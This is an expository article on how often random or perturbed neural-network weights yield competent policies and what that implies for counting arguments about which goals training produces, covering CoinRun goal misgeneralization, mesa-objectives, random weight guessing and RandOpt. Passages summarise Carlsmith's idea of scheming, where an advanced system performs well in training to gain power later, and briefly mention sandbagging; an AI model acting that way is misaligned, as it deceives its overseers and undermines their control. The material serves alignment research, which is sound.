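# What the abundance of competent policies implies about the goals that training produces

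## Random policies, learned goals and the inference between them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine its output for any input. When a network controls something, such as a robot arm or a video game character, it computes a policy, which is a rule that turns what the system observes into what it does next. Engineers normally start with random weights and run a training procedure that gradually changes them until the policy does well at a task.

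Researchers have asked two different questions about this process. One is how rare good policies are, meaning how often a system with randomly drawn weights could do the task without any training. The other is which goals a trained system ends up with. This question comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. A family of arguments in that field, usually called counting arguments, starts from the observation that a great many goals would lead a system to do well in training, but only a few of them match what the developers intended. The conclusion is that training will probably produce an unintended goal.

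Both questions are about how much of a space of possibilities has a certain property. Whether an abundance of good policies bears on which goals training produces depends on several assumptions that are easy to confuse, and a small example helps to separate them.

### A coin at the end of the level

The example is CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced as a test for game-playing agents. A program can generate a practically unlimited number of levels, which vary considerably in layout and difficulty. In every level, the character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some moving, that kill the character on contact. The level ends when the character dies, collects the coin or runs out of time.

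Collecting the coin is the only event that earns reward, the number that training is meant to increase. The agent is a neural network that takes in the picture on the screen and outputs a move. Its weights start out random, so at first it mostly moves aimlessly. After each batch of play, gradient descent works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the agent's results, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that helps. After enough repetitions, the agent finishes levels reliably. The training distribution is the range of levels the agent practises on, together with how often each sort of level comes up.

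The designers wanted such an agent to get the coin. But on every level in the training distribution, an agent that wants to reach the right-hand end of the level makes the same moves and earns the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used CoinRun to study this ambiguity, mentions a third possible goal, heading for a tall, left-facing wall, because the coin in training always lies next to one. The paper describes the situation as underspecification, meaning that several patterns account for the training experience equally well. These goals lead to different behavior only on levels that training never included, for instance when the coin lies halfway along. When the study tested its trained agents on levels like that, they mostly ran past the coin.

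### Volumes and shares

To speak of random policies at all, one needs a distribution over weights, which is a recipe for drawing them. A common recipe draws each weight independently from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The *volume* of a property is then the probability that weights drawn from the distribution have it. In symbols, if D is the distribution and A is the set of all weight settings with the property,

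V(A) = P(w ∈ A), where w is a random draw from D.

The word "volume" suggests geometry, and it is fair to picture a region taking up part of a space, but the distribution determines how heavily each part of the space counts. The same set of networks can therefore have a large volume under one distribution and a tiny volume under another.

The *competence volume* is the volume of all weights whose policy scores at least a set threshold on a task. If S(w) is the score and s the threshold, it is P(S(w) ≥ s). It therefore depends on three choices: the task, the threshold and the distribution. The *goal share* of a particular goal G is the fraction of the competence volume whose policies pursue G:

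g(G) = P(the policy pursues G, given that S(w) ≥ s).

Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that someone draws 100,000 sets of weights for the coin game and that 200 of the resulting agents reach the coin on at least nine levels in ten. The estimated competence volume at that threshold is 0.002, though a real network that reads pixels would almost certainly succeed far less often. Suppose also that on levels with the coin in the middle, 120 of the 200 run to the right-hand end regardless, 50 go for the coin, and 30 pursue no recognizable goal. By that test, the goal share of "go right" is 0.6 and that of "get the coin" is 0.25, so the volume of competent coin-seekers is 0.002 × 0.25, or 0.0005. The 120 and the 50 would have looked alike on the original levels, so someone who kept only the scores from those levels could estimate the competence volume but not the goal shares.

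The definition of a goal share uses the awkward word "pursue". *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplies the vocabulary that most later discussion uses. It calls a system an optimiser if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents. When training produces a network that does this, the objective that guides the network's search is its *mesa-objective*. The network pursues this goal, which may differ from the base objective, the criterion by which training selected the network. In the coin game, the base objective is reward for the coin, and a trained agent that planned routes to the right-hand wall would have a different mesa-objective.

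A trained network need not have any mesa-objective. An agent could play CoinRun well through a few habits, such as holding the right arrow and jumping at gaps, without representing a destination or comparing routes to it. It would still have what Hubinger and colleagues call a behavioural objective, the objective that its behaviour appears to serve, but this is a weak condition, since by their account even a bottle cap has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The findings of Langosco and colleagues concern behavioural objectives, and they state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. Goal shares therefore depend on whether one sorts policies by behaviour on new levels, as in the made-up figures above, or by internal workings. If one sorts by internal workings, part of the competence volume may belong to no goal, and the shares will then add up to less than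 one.

### What random draws show, and what training leaves open

Random draws do sometimes give good policies. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, took three very small network designs, drew 10,000 sets of weights for each from the standard normal distribution, and scored the resulting controllers on five standard control tasks without any training. On CartPole, where the controller must balance a pole on a moving cart, over 3% of the simplest networks scored well enough to count as solving the task. Oller and colleagues propose measuring a task's difficulty by the "probability mass in the weight space" that acceptable solutions occupy, which is the same quantity as the competence volume. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, took large language models that had already gone through pretraining, the long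 first phase of training on broad data, and added small random changes to their weights. They measured solution density, the probability that such a change improves the model's score on a task by a set margin, and found that it was substantial in large pretrained models but tiny around untrained weights.

Training scores what a system does, and many goals can lead to the same behavior. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Rewarding it for reaching a door is then equivalent to rewarding it for reaching something red, so an agent with either objective will do well until it meets a blue door. They call this unidentifiability, and reason that when the training environment does not distinguish between objectives, there are many more ways to succeed with a wrong objective than with the right one. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming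 AIs*, considers the most worrying case, in which a sufficiently advanced system might understand that it is in training and perform well in order to gain power later. He calls this scheming. If performing well is a good strategy for gaining power, a very wide variety of goals would motivate a system to do so, whereas the other goals compatible with good performance are much more specific.

### The inference in four steps

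Someone who wants to get from the abundance of competent policies to a prediction about goals has to go through something like the following.

1. Competent policies fill a measurable volume of weight space.
2. That volume divides among goals in some proportion.
3. The measure used in counting, meaning the rule that says how much each possibility weighs, is the right one.
4. Training selects in proportion to that measure.

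If all four hold, the probability that training produces a system with goal G is roughly the goal share g(G), so if one goal takes up most of the competence volume, training will probably produce a system with that goal.

Experiments like those of Oller and colleagues bear only on the claim that competent policies fill a measurable volume, not on the claims further down the list. Oller and colleagues record the total reward in each episode. Gan and Isola record benchmark scores, and they say explicitly that by "expert" they mean a model that does well on a task's benchmark, which may reflect format, skill, personality, knowledge or any mixture of these. Measuring abundance shows how many draws pass the threshold, but not what the successful policies would do in other settings or what, if anything, they are trying to achieve.

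The second step, dividing the volume among goals, needs separate evidence. Any rule for sorting policies by goal will divide the volume somehow, but finding the proportions requires either levels on which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour or a way to read a goal off the network's internals. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that there is a determinate goal to read off. They view talk of goals as a way of categorising patterns of behaviour.

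The choice of measure matters because different natural ways of counting may give different answers. One is to list the goals that fit the coin levels (the coin, the right-hand end, the wall) and assign each a probability of one third. Another is to sample network weights and see which goals result. Far more weight settings may produce an agent that runs right than one that recognises a coin. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, argues that "random" has no meaning without some knowledge of the sampling process. Reasoning about "the space of goals" projects complicated systems onto a simpler space, which can distort proportions, much as a Mercator map makes Greenland look nearly as large as Africa.

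Even with the right measure, training might not follow it. Gradient descent starts at one setting of the weights and moves step by step through neighbouring settings, rather than sampling networks at random. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a network which would score very well can remain out of reach if the networks around it score badly. A goal with a large share of the measure could therefore be harder to reach than one with a small share. Carlsmith himself warns that arguments from the number or "measure" of goals can go wrong by neglecting the selection pressure that training applies. Belrose and Pope object more broadly to inferring that networks are likely to have a property because "more" networks have it. Their objection applies both to the measure and to the claim that training follows it.

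### Two uses of the same finding

People can draw opposite conclusions from the abundance of competent policies. One is that competence doesn't require an inner goal. The simplest CartPole controllers that Oller and colleagues sampled at random have four inputs, two outputs and eight weights, and it is hard to see how eight numbers could hold both an objective and a procedure for searching by it. If chance alone can produce policies like these, good performance on such a task is weak evidence that a network has an inner goal. Hubinger and colleagues allow for this on easy tasks. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training doesn't need to produce an optimiser for it. Belrose and Pope expect the same of AI systems much more broadly. They describe a trained network as a collection of heuristics activated by different contexts, which people may or may not choose to interpret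 as a goal.

The other use of abundance is as evidence that selecting for competence leaves goals open. Hubinger and colleagues measure selection in bits, with one bit for each halving of the space of candidates. Picking out the successful 3% of policies on CartPole takes only about five bits, since log₂(1/0.03) ≈ 5.1. Picking out a goal shared by one eighth of those policies would take three more bits, and reward can't supply them if all those policies earn the same amount. On this reading, a large competence volume means that success rules out rather little.

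Bensinger makes an argument of this form about plans in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He considers drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, weighted by length, knowing only that it would achieve some hugely ambitious feat of technology. He holds that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because most plans that succeed at something so hard also involve gathering resources and removing threats. He separately claims that the systems current machine learning is heading towards will, in the important respects, have more in common with plans drawn at random than with anything a civilisation of brilliant people would devise.

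## How often random weights give a competent policy from scratch

The most direct way to measure a competence volume is to draw a network's weights at random and score it without training, which is usually called random weight guessing. Oller and colleagues standardized this procedure to compare five tasks. Random weights did well enough over 3% of the time on CartPole, the easiest task, and almost never on the other four.

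### Guessing on five control tasks

The tasks come from OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of test environments. Besides CartPole, they include Pendulum, where the controller must swing up a hanging rod and hold it upright, and Acrobot, where it must swing the tip of a two-jointed arm above a line. In MountainCar and MountainCarContinuous, a car too weak to drive straight out of a valley has to rock back and forth to escape. The main difference is that the controller chooses from a few fixed options in MountainCar and can vary the strength of its push in MountainCarContinuous.

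The procedure is the same for every task:

1. Choose a network design. There are three: inputs wired straight to outputs (a linear policy), one hidden layer of four units, and two hidden layers of four units each. For CartPole these have 8, 24 and 40 weights.
2. Draw each weight independently from the standard normal distribution.
3. Run the network for 20 episodes, meaning 20 separate attempts at the task, without changing the weights, and record the total reward of each.
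4. Average the 20 totals to get the network's score, and repeat until there are 10,000 networks of that design.

The share of the 10,000 scores at or above a threshold estimates the competence volume at that threshold. Oller and colleagues took the thresholds for "solved" from public leaderboards. They ran every design with and without bias terms, which are constants added to a unit's input. The networks without bias terms generally did better, and the table covers only those.

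| Task | Score needed | Best linear network | Best with one hidden layer | Best with two hidden layers | Share of draws that solve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 | over 3% (linear) |
| MountainCarContinuous | 90 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 96.1 | under 0.1%, two hidden layers only |
| MountainCar | −110 | −120.2 | −137.7 | −123.3 | 0 of 10,000 per design |
| Acrobot | −60 | −75.6 | −77.3 | −76.0 | 0 of 10,000 per design |
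| Pendulum | −140 | −811.6 | −870.4 | −635.3 | 0 of 10,000 per design |

Oller and colleagues state the CartPole share. The other shares follow from the best scores and 99.9th percentiles they list. Their best average on MountainCar fell about ten points short of the score needed to solve it, although they name it among the tasks that simple networks can solve. With bias terms, no network solved any of the last four tasks.

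If a share p of random draws succeeds, the average number of draws before the first success is 1/p. For CartPole that is about 33 draws, and a batch of 100 draws contains at least one success with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If 10,000 draws produce no successes, the share is probably below about 0.03%, but it may not be zero. Much smaller shares are impractical to measure by direct sampling and have to be estimated another way.

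### What changes the measured share

On some tasks, the share of networks that count as competent depends heavily on the threshold. In MountainCar, every time step subtracts one point and the episode stops after 200 steps, so a score of −200 means that the car never got out of the valley. One linear network in a thousand averaged −144 or better. With a threshold of −150, the share would therefore be at least 0.1%, whereas at −110 it is indistinguishable from zero. In CartPole, a somewhat lower threshold would probably not change the share much, because the number of networks falls steadily as the score rises and then jumps in the top band, from 195 to the maximum of 200.

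How often random weights count as competent also depends on whether the threshold applies to an average or to a single attempt. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, applied the same method to simulated robot arms that have to reach a target. They drew 10,000 networks with two hidden layers of 32 units and ran each for 500 episodes. On the simplest arms, with a single link and a reward that grows as the tip approaches the target, no network's average was close to the maximum. Networks came close in a few individual episodes, probably because the arm happened to start near its target. When the arm had two links and the reward depended on reaching the target, random policies failed wherever the arm started.

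The evidence doesn't support a general rule that larger networks, with more weights to get right, have smaller competence volumes. On MountainCarContinuous, none of the 10,000 draws for a linear policy with two weights scored above zero, and the only solutions came from the design with 28 weights. Some older results for recurrent networks, which feed their own outputs back in as inputs, are mixed. In *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing* (1999, in print 2001), Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio guessed weights until a network classified 100 training sequences correctly. To tell whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s, they needed 2,906 guesses on average with one hidden unit and 2,797 with ten. Removing the connections from the ten hidden units to themselves reduced this to 250. For recognising strings that obey a simple grammar, going from three hidden units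 to ten raised the average from 1,511 to 17,953.

The scale of the weights is sometimes irrelevant and sometimes decisive. Oller and colleagues got nearly the same results from uniform and normal distributions and saw no need to tune the spread. For linear CartPole policies there is a simple reason why the spread cannot matter. Let x be the four observed numbers (the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and angular velocity), and let w₁ and w₂ be the weights leading to "push left" and "push right". The network chooses the larger of tanh(w₁·x) and tanh(w₂·x). Because tanh always rises with its input, the network pushes right exactly when

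(w₂ − w₁)·x > 0.

Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change this condition. The competence volume here is the fraction of possible directions of w₂ − w₁ in four-dimensional space for which the policy balances the pole.

This argument doesn't hold for networks with hidden layers, although Nkhumise and colleagues found little change on one of their arm tasks when they doubled the variance, switched to a uniform distribution or widened the layers to 256 units. But Schmidhuber and colleagues warn that drawing weights from −0.1 to 0.1 can give quite different results from drawing them from −5 to 5. In their easiest task, for example, a single unit that feeds its output back to itself must remember, for at least 500 steps, which of two classes the first input signalled. It can do this only if the feedback weight is greater than 1, because otherwise the stored value fades away. They drew the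 three free parameters from −100 to 100 and needed six guesses on average, which is close to the eight one would expect if only the three signs mattered. If they had drawn from −0.1 to 0.1, the share of weight settings that solve the task would have been practically zero.

### Random search that learns from its draws

Some of the best-known results come from methods that are also called "random search" but don't draw each policy's weights from scratch. The clearest case is augmented random search, which *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) used to make simulated bodies walk, hop and swim.

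The method starts from a linear policy whose weights, arranged in a matrix M, are all zero. In each round it draws N random directions δ₁, …, δ_N in weight space and tries two policies per direction, one with weights M + νδₖ and one with M − νδₖ, where ν is a small number. Call the two rewards rₖ⁺ and rₖ⁻. The method ranks the directions by the better of their two rewards, keeps the best b, and updates the weights:

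M ← M + (α / bσ) Σ (rₖ⁺ − rₖ⁻) δₖ,

where the sum runs over the directions it kept, σ is the standard deviation of their rewards and α sets the step size. The weights thus move towards changes that raised the reward and away from changes that lowered it. In its stronger versions, the method also rescales each observation by its running mean and spread.

A one-legged hopper reached the target score after 1,973 episodes on average, and a humanoid after about 142,600. The best humanoid policy averaged a reward of 11,600, higher than any Mania and colleagues had found in the literature. When they repeated the search with 100 random seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on every body except a two-legged walker, where it succeeded 20% of the time.

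None of these numbers is a volume. The 70% is the success rate of a whole search, in which every draw after the first round depends on how earlier draws scored. The success rate of such a search can be far higher than the volume. Suppose a lock has twenty switches and one correct setting. That setting has a volume of 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, but someone who hears a click each time a switch is in the right position can open the lock in at most twenty flips. Oller and colleagues propose calling such methods "randomized search" and describe them as closely related to stochastic gradient descent, the version of gradient descent that uses random batches of data.

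Evolution strategies belong with them. These methods keep a bell curve over the weights, sample a batch of policies from it, rank them, and shift the centre of the curve towards the best. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reported that one such method matched A3C, a leading gradient-based algorithm, on most Atari video games while using three to ten times as much data. Wong, de Nobel and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Linear Policy Networks*, later showed that successful policies can be very small. They gave their agents the 128 bytes of the game console's memory instead of the screen. A linear policy with 768 weights scored an average of 1,972 on Space Invaders, against 1,976 for DQN, a deep learning agent with about 1.5 million weights that played from pixels. On the humanoid, several of their runs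 found linear policies with rewards of around 8,000.

One of their results does indicate how common competent policies are among random weights. In the first round of an evolution strategy, nothing has yet been learned, so the draws are independent. On CartPole, Wong and colleagues found solutions within the first few rounds, which they attribute to pure random sampling from a standard normal distribution. That agrees with the 3% estimate. Once the strategy starts to learn, its scores no longer indicate how common good policies are. The Space Invaders score, for example, shows only that a good linear policy exists.

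### Architectures that tolerate random weights

A third line of work leaves the weights random and searches for wiring that works well. Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, began with sparse networks that had no hidden units. They tested each network several times, each time setting all its connections to the same value from the list −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. They ranked the networks by average score and simplicity, then varied the best by inserting a unit, adding a connection or changing a unit's activation function, which determines how the unit responds to its input. For a harder version of CartPole, in which the pole starts hanging down, they repeated this for 1,024 generations of 192 networks.

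When all connections shared one random weight, the best network Gaier and Ha found for the swing-up task averaged 515 points, while a conventional network averaged 7. After full training of their individual weights, the two networks scored 932 and 918. The pattern was similar for a two-legged walker and a racing car. But when each connection had its own random weight, the best swing-up network's average fell to 57, and the walker and the racing car both scored below zero.

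They originally wanted to find networks that worked with individually random weights. At one point they seemed to have succeeded, but then they discovered a bug that gave every connection the same random value.

These scores don't measure the fraction of weight space that gives a competent policy, for two reasons. First, the search went through up to nearly 200,000 candidate designs for the swing-up task and selected one that did well, so the wiring already contains information about how to swing up a pole. Second, giving all 52 connections in the winning swing-up network the same weight confines it to a single line through a 52-dimensional space, and independent draws land on that line with probability zero. The figure of 57 does come from independent weights, but it is an average score for a specially selected design, not the share of random weight settings that score above a threshold.

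*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a related method that gives each connection its own fixed random weight and looks for a good subnetwork by learning which connections to keep. Here too the weights are random, but the network is not a random draw, because the method trains the choice of connections instead of the weights.

### Guessing at Atari scale

Oller and colleagues tested only tiny networks. In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) tried choosing weights at random for networks with over four million weights, which played 13 Atari games from the screen. This was a check on a genetic algorithm, which breeds new networks from the best of the previous generation. The algorithm had found good players so quickly, sometimes in its first generation, that they wondered whether it was doing anything beyond lucky sampling. So they drew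 networks from the distribution used to start the algorithm (biases at zero, each weight normal with a variance of one over the number of connections entering the unit), gave this search about a billion frames of play, and recorded the best policy.

The genetic algorithm beat guessing on every game, significantly on nine. But guessing beat DQN on three games, an evolution strategy on three and A3C on six. In Frostbite, where the player hops across moving ice floes to build an igloo, guessing scored 1,164 against 797 for DQN. One guessed policy built the igloo, went straight in for the large reward and then did the same on a harder level, scoring 3,620. Its median score over 200 test runs was 3,170, so its success did not depend on one starting position.

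This comes closer to a volume measurement than augmented random search does, because the draws were independent. But Such and colleagues report the best policy, not how many policies reached a given score. They capped episodes at 20,000 frames, so a billion frames allows at least 50,000 episodes, and the best policy may well be one in tens of thousands. The result is surprising because it shows that sophisticated play has a volume above zero under this distribution, but it does not show that such play is common. Guessing also scored far below DQN elsewhere, such as on Atlantis, where it scored 26,371 against DQN's 279,987. The comparison was with the original DQN, although stronger variants already existed.

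### Does success by guessing show that a task is easy?

In the 1990s, researchers were testing new recurrent-network algorithms on problems that required a long memory. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996), in *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, pointed out that guessing solved several of these problems faster than the algorithms being promoted with them. Schmidhuber and colleagues made the point systematically in the 1999 chapter. They argued that a problem is not a convincing benchmark if its solutions are dense in weight space, and that designers should build tasks on which guessing fails. Two decades later, Oller and colleagues similarly called CartPole trivial. Wong and colleagues also conclude that current benchmarks are easier than people had assumed.

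This is a serious objection to drawing large conclusions from the abundance of competent policies, because it implies that the abundance depends partly on which tasks people have measured. The chapter's own experiments show how quickly it can disappear. Adding a little noise to the inputs of the odd-or-even task raised the average number of guesses from 2,906 to 41,400. In another task, making the network recognise a pattern of three real numbers instead of a single sign raised the average from 1,247 to about 68,000. Schmidhuber and colleagues expected guessing to be completely infeasible on realistic tasks, which need either many weights or very precise ones. The 2026 robot-arm results fit that expectation, as does Gan and Isola's finding that random changes to untrained language-model weights almost never help.

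However, the objection goes too far as a general claim, because a task that is easy to solve by guessing can still be hard for a learning method. Wong and colleagues found that gradient-based methods needed around 200,000 time steps to solve CartPole with deep networks and could not find a good linear policy, even though good linear policies are so common that a few dozen random guesses will usually find one.

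Training can also solve tasks that random draws do not. None of the 30,000 bias-free networks that Oller and colleagues drew for Pendulum came near a solution, but soft actor-critic, a standard gradient-based method, solved it within 500,000 time steps in experiments by Wong and colleagues. The same method learned all six robot-arm tasks studied by Nkhumise and colleagues, although the hardest required an additional technique for learning from failed attempts. Nkhumise and colleagues also tested two published difficulty scores calculated from random draws. By one score, the two-link arm was the easiest of three arms with the same kind of reward, but it took the longest to learn.

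A large competence volume seems to show that a task is easy to solve by guessing with a particular network and weight distribution. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that a problem that can be solved by guessing on one architecture may be a useful benchmark for another. A small volume is little evidence of whether training will succeed, because gradient descent can reach competent policies that are far too rare to find by chance.

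### Competence without an internal goal

The smallest of these policies can be written out in full, so we can check whether they contain a goal. The linear CartPole controller amounts to four numbers, the components of w₂ − w₁. It multiplies each by the matching observation, adds up the results and pushes right if the sum is positive. Nothing in this calculation represents an upright pole, compares possible futures or scores them, so the controller is not an optimiser in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. At most it has a behavioural objective, since an observer can describe it as keeping the pole up.

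Gaier and Ha's swing-up networks are a somewhat richer example, and they are small enough to read as diagrams. Some connections push the cart back towards the centre of the track. Another applies force when the pole is still and eases off as the pole speeds up. As the cart nears the edge, the two influences oppose each other, the cart snaps back, and the pole swings up. If the pole falls, this repeats. The mechanism is a few opposing reflexes, though an observer might well describe the network as trying to get the pole upright and starting over when it fails.

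Policies found by adaptive search are also useful here, because showing that a policy exists doesn't require measuring how much of weight space such policies fill. A linear humanoid controller turns 376 measurements of the body into 17 joint torques, again by weighted sums. Mania and colleagues found linear controllers that walk, and others that hop on one leg, go backwards or move in a swirl. So a policy can do a task that researchers once counted among the hardest in the field without any internal search.

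It is unclear how far this applies to larger systems. A linear policy lacks an internal goal because its architecture cannot hold one, whether such policies make up 3% of draws or a billionth. The Frostbite player found by random guessing is harder to judge. It had four million weights, and it built an igloo and went in as though it had planned to. Because its weights were random, it seems very unlikely to be an elaborate planner, but its score and its behaviour on the screen cannot settle whether it is one.

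## How often random changes to a pretrained model give a task expert

A language model has billions of weights, so guessing them from scratch is hopeless. Gan and Isola instead tried small random changes, or perturbations, to the weights of a pretrained model. When the model was large, many perturbations left it at least as good at a given task as before, and a vote among the best perturbed models rivalled standard training methods. Other researchers have since reproduced the gains, but they dispute what these show about the surrounding weights.

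### Solution density

Let θ be the pretrained weights and s(θ) the model's score on a task. The solution density for a margin m is

δ(m) = P(s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m), where ε is a random draw from N(0, σ²I).

Each weight receives a separate random change, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, which Gan and Isola set to 0.001. Solution density is a kind of competence volume, but its distribution is centred on one trained network, and its threshold rises and falls with that network's score.

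The experiment covered Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models, in versions from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights (0.5B to 32B), with 500 randomly perturbed models at each size. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the share that did at least as well as the original model rose from 0% at 0.5B to 64% at 32B. On Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

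These percentages use a margin of zero, so they count every perturbed model that at least matches the original. This is a lenient test. If noise changed which questions a model got right without changing its ability, about half of the perturbed models would still pass. Part of the rise could therefore mean that noise of this size damages large models less. That can't be the whole explanation, because the density also rose with size when Gan and Isola required an improvement of 5%. They describe small models as in a needle-in-a-haystack regime and large ones as surrounded by a "thicket" of solutions.

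### Specialists or all-round improvements?

A perturbed model that does better on one task might do better on everything, or it might gain in one place and lose in another. To find out which, Gan and Isola scored 500 perturbations on seven tasks: Countdown, GSM8K, two sets of harder mathematics problems (MATH-500 and OlympiadBench), short Python programs (MBPP), putting shuffled story sentences in order (ROCStories), and sorting chemical reactions into ten classes (USPTO). They ranked the perturbations on each task and calculated the correlation C between the rankings for every pair of tasks. Their measure, spectral discordance, is one minus the average correlation:

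D = 1 − [1 / (M(M − 1))] Σ C_jk,

where M is the number of tasks and the sum runs over all pairs of different tasks j and k. If the same perturbations come out on top everywhere, D is 0. If a perturbation's rank on one task carries no information about its rank on another, D is 1. With seven tasks it can reach about 1.17, when the rankings tend to oppose each other.

D rose steadily with model size. Gan and Isola conclude that the perturbed models are specialists, and their summary for general readers compares a large model to "a large team of hidden specialists". A value of D near 1 is not enough to establish this, because scores that differed only by chance would also be uncorrelated across tasks. However, their plots of individual perturbations do show clusters with shared strengths and weaknesses, such as being good at mathematics and poor at chemistry.

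A small experiment suggests that variety among a network's perturbed copies depends on variety in its pretraining. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue curves, then looked for perturbed copies that continued a straight line well. They found none when the network was untrained. After pretraining on a mixture of lines, waves and other shapes, the perturbed copies continued the line in different ways, some of them correctly. After pretraining on lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect and its perturbed copies all behaved alike. Gan and Isola leave open whether the same holds for language models.

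### Guess, select and vote

If good perturbations are common, a very crude training method should work. Gan and Isola call theirs RandOpt:

1. Draw N random perturbations of the pretrained weights, each with a noise scale of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score every perturbed model on a small training set, usually 200 questions.
3. Keep the best K.
4. On each new question, let all K models answer and return the most common answer.

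RandOpt uses no gradients, and no draw depends on an earlier one, so it is guessing in the strict sense, unlike augmented random search or evolution strategies. The main experiments used N = 5,000 and K = 50. RandOpt raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Countdown from 10.8% to 63.6%. With the same training compute, an evolution strategy reached 60.3%, while PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning methods, stayed at about 10%. On GSM8K, RandOpt raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 58.8% to 76.4%, while GRPO reached 72.1%.

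Gan and Isola acknowledge that the comparison favours RandOpt, which took a vote among fifty models, while the models trained with PPO and GRPO answered each question once. When they used voting for the competing methods too, all of them scored about 79% on Countdown with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, compared with 85.0% for RandOpt and 64.8% for the original model.

Untrained networks of every size tested still scored near zero on Countdown with RandOpt. The method didn't help GPT-2, an older model with 0.1 billion weights, and it helped Qwen2.5-0.5B only a little. The large gains began at around 1.5 billion weights.

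Gan and Isola also found that their code mistakenly reused the same random numbers for every block of weights of the same shape, so the perturbations were not quite the independent draws in the definition. This seems to matter little. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-3B, the original code gave 54.0% and independent noise gave 55.6%.

### How good is a single perturbed model?

Much of RandOpt's gain comes from the vote among perturbed models rather than from a single expert. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) cites the original results for Qwen2.5-1.5B with K = 1, where only the best-scoring perturbation answers. That model scored 48.5% on MATH-500 and 67.9% on GSM8K, compared with 59.7% and 76.4% for fifty voters. The unperturbed model scored 43.2% and 58.8%, so the best single model delivered about a third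 of the gain on MATH-500 and half of it on GSM8K.

When Cendra and colleagues ran RandOpt themselves with a smaller budget of 1,000 draws, the single winners did even worse. On MATH-500, the winning 1.5B model averaged 39.8%, slightly below the unperturbed model's 41.0%, but a vote among the top twenty reached 53.6%. On GSM8K, the single winner beat the unperturbed model, 66.1% to 61.5%.

One reason is that picking the top scorer out of hundreds partly rewards luck on the 200 selection questions. Cendra and colleagues examined all 200 candidates from one of their searches, which chose perturbations adaptively within a 64-dimensional slice of weight space. Among the best candidates, scores on the selection questions ranged from about 80% to 88%, but accuracy on the test questions stayed at about 68% across that range. A density estimate avoids this bias because it doesn't involve picking a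 winner. But the few perturbations that appear to improve a model most are probably less exceptional than their selection scores suggest.

Strong single models may exist but be rare. In one run on Countdown with Qwen2.5-3B, the adaptive search found a perturbation that scored 34.5% on test questions, more than twice the original model's 15.5%. Cendra and colleagues never found that region again, even when they searched the same slice, and RandOpt never produced a candidate as good.

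### Format, skill and the most common answer

A model's benchmark score can rise without the model solving more problems. The program that marks GSM8K answers may look for the final number after a particular marker, and a model that solves the problem but omits the marker gets no credit. Gan and Isola separated formatting gains from the other gains of Qwen2.5-3B on 1,319 test questions, using 3,000 draws and fifty voters. The ensemble scored 86.7%. Of that score, 19.0 points came from questions that the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 points came from questions that it had answered incorrectly. The ensemble lost 0.7 points on questions that the original model had got right.

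So about three fifths of the improvement came from formatting. These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% on GSM8K under the strict marking, whereas it scored 79.8% in the main results, presumably because the marking there was more forgiving. A perturbation's apparent benefit therefore depends heavily on how answers are marked. This isn't specific to random guessing, since GRPO's gains also came partly from formatting.

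Gan and Isola tested whether the original models might have been sandbagging (performing below their real ability), in which case noise could have improved their results just by disrupting that behavior. They think this is unlikely because RandOpt also improved the base version of OLMo-3-7B, whose training data and methods are public and include no deliberate sandbagging. They grant that the noise could be making other superficial fixes.

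The chemistry task, USPTO, is a more extreme case. Always naming the most common reaction class would score 31.9%. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) ran the released RandOpt code on Qwen2.5 in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. Accuracy rose to exactly 31.9% for both the 1.5B model, from 6.3%, and the 3B model, from 7.0%. Under the definition of solution density, a model that gives the same answer to every question can count as a large improvement.

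### The same gains from a frozen model

Dufour and colleagues replied to Gan and Isola, and they do not dispute that RandOpt works. Using the original code with 5,000 draws and fifty voters, they found gains on all seven tasks for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, including 25.2 points on Countdown and 19.0 on MATH-500. They asked whether the gains require changes throughout the network.

They first perturbed one decoder block at a time. A language model passes its input through a stack of such blocks, each with its own weights. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 66.6% on Countdown unperturbed and 90.8% with RandOpt at 2,000 draws. Perturbing any single block recovered much of this gain, and perturbing only a single component of the first block recovered at least 85% of the gain.

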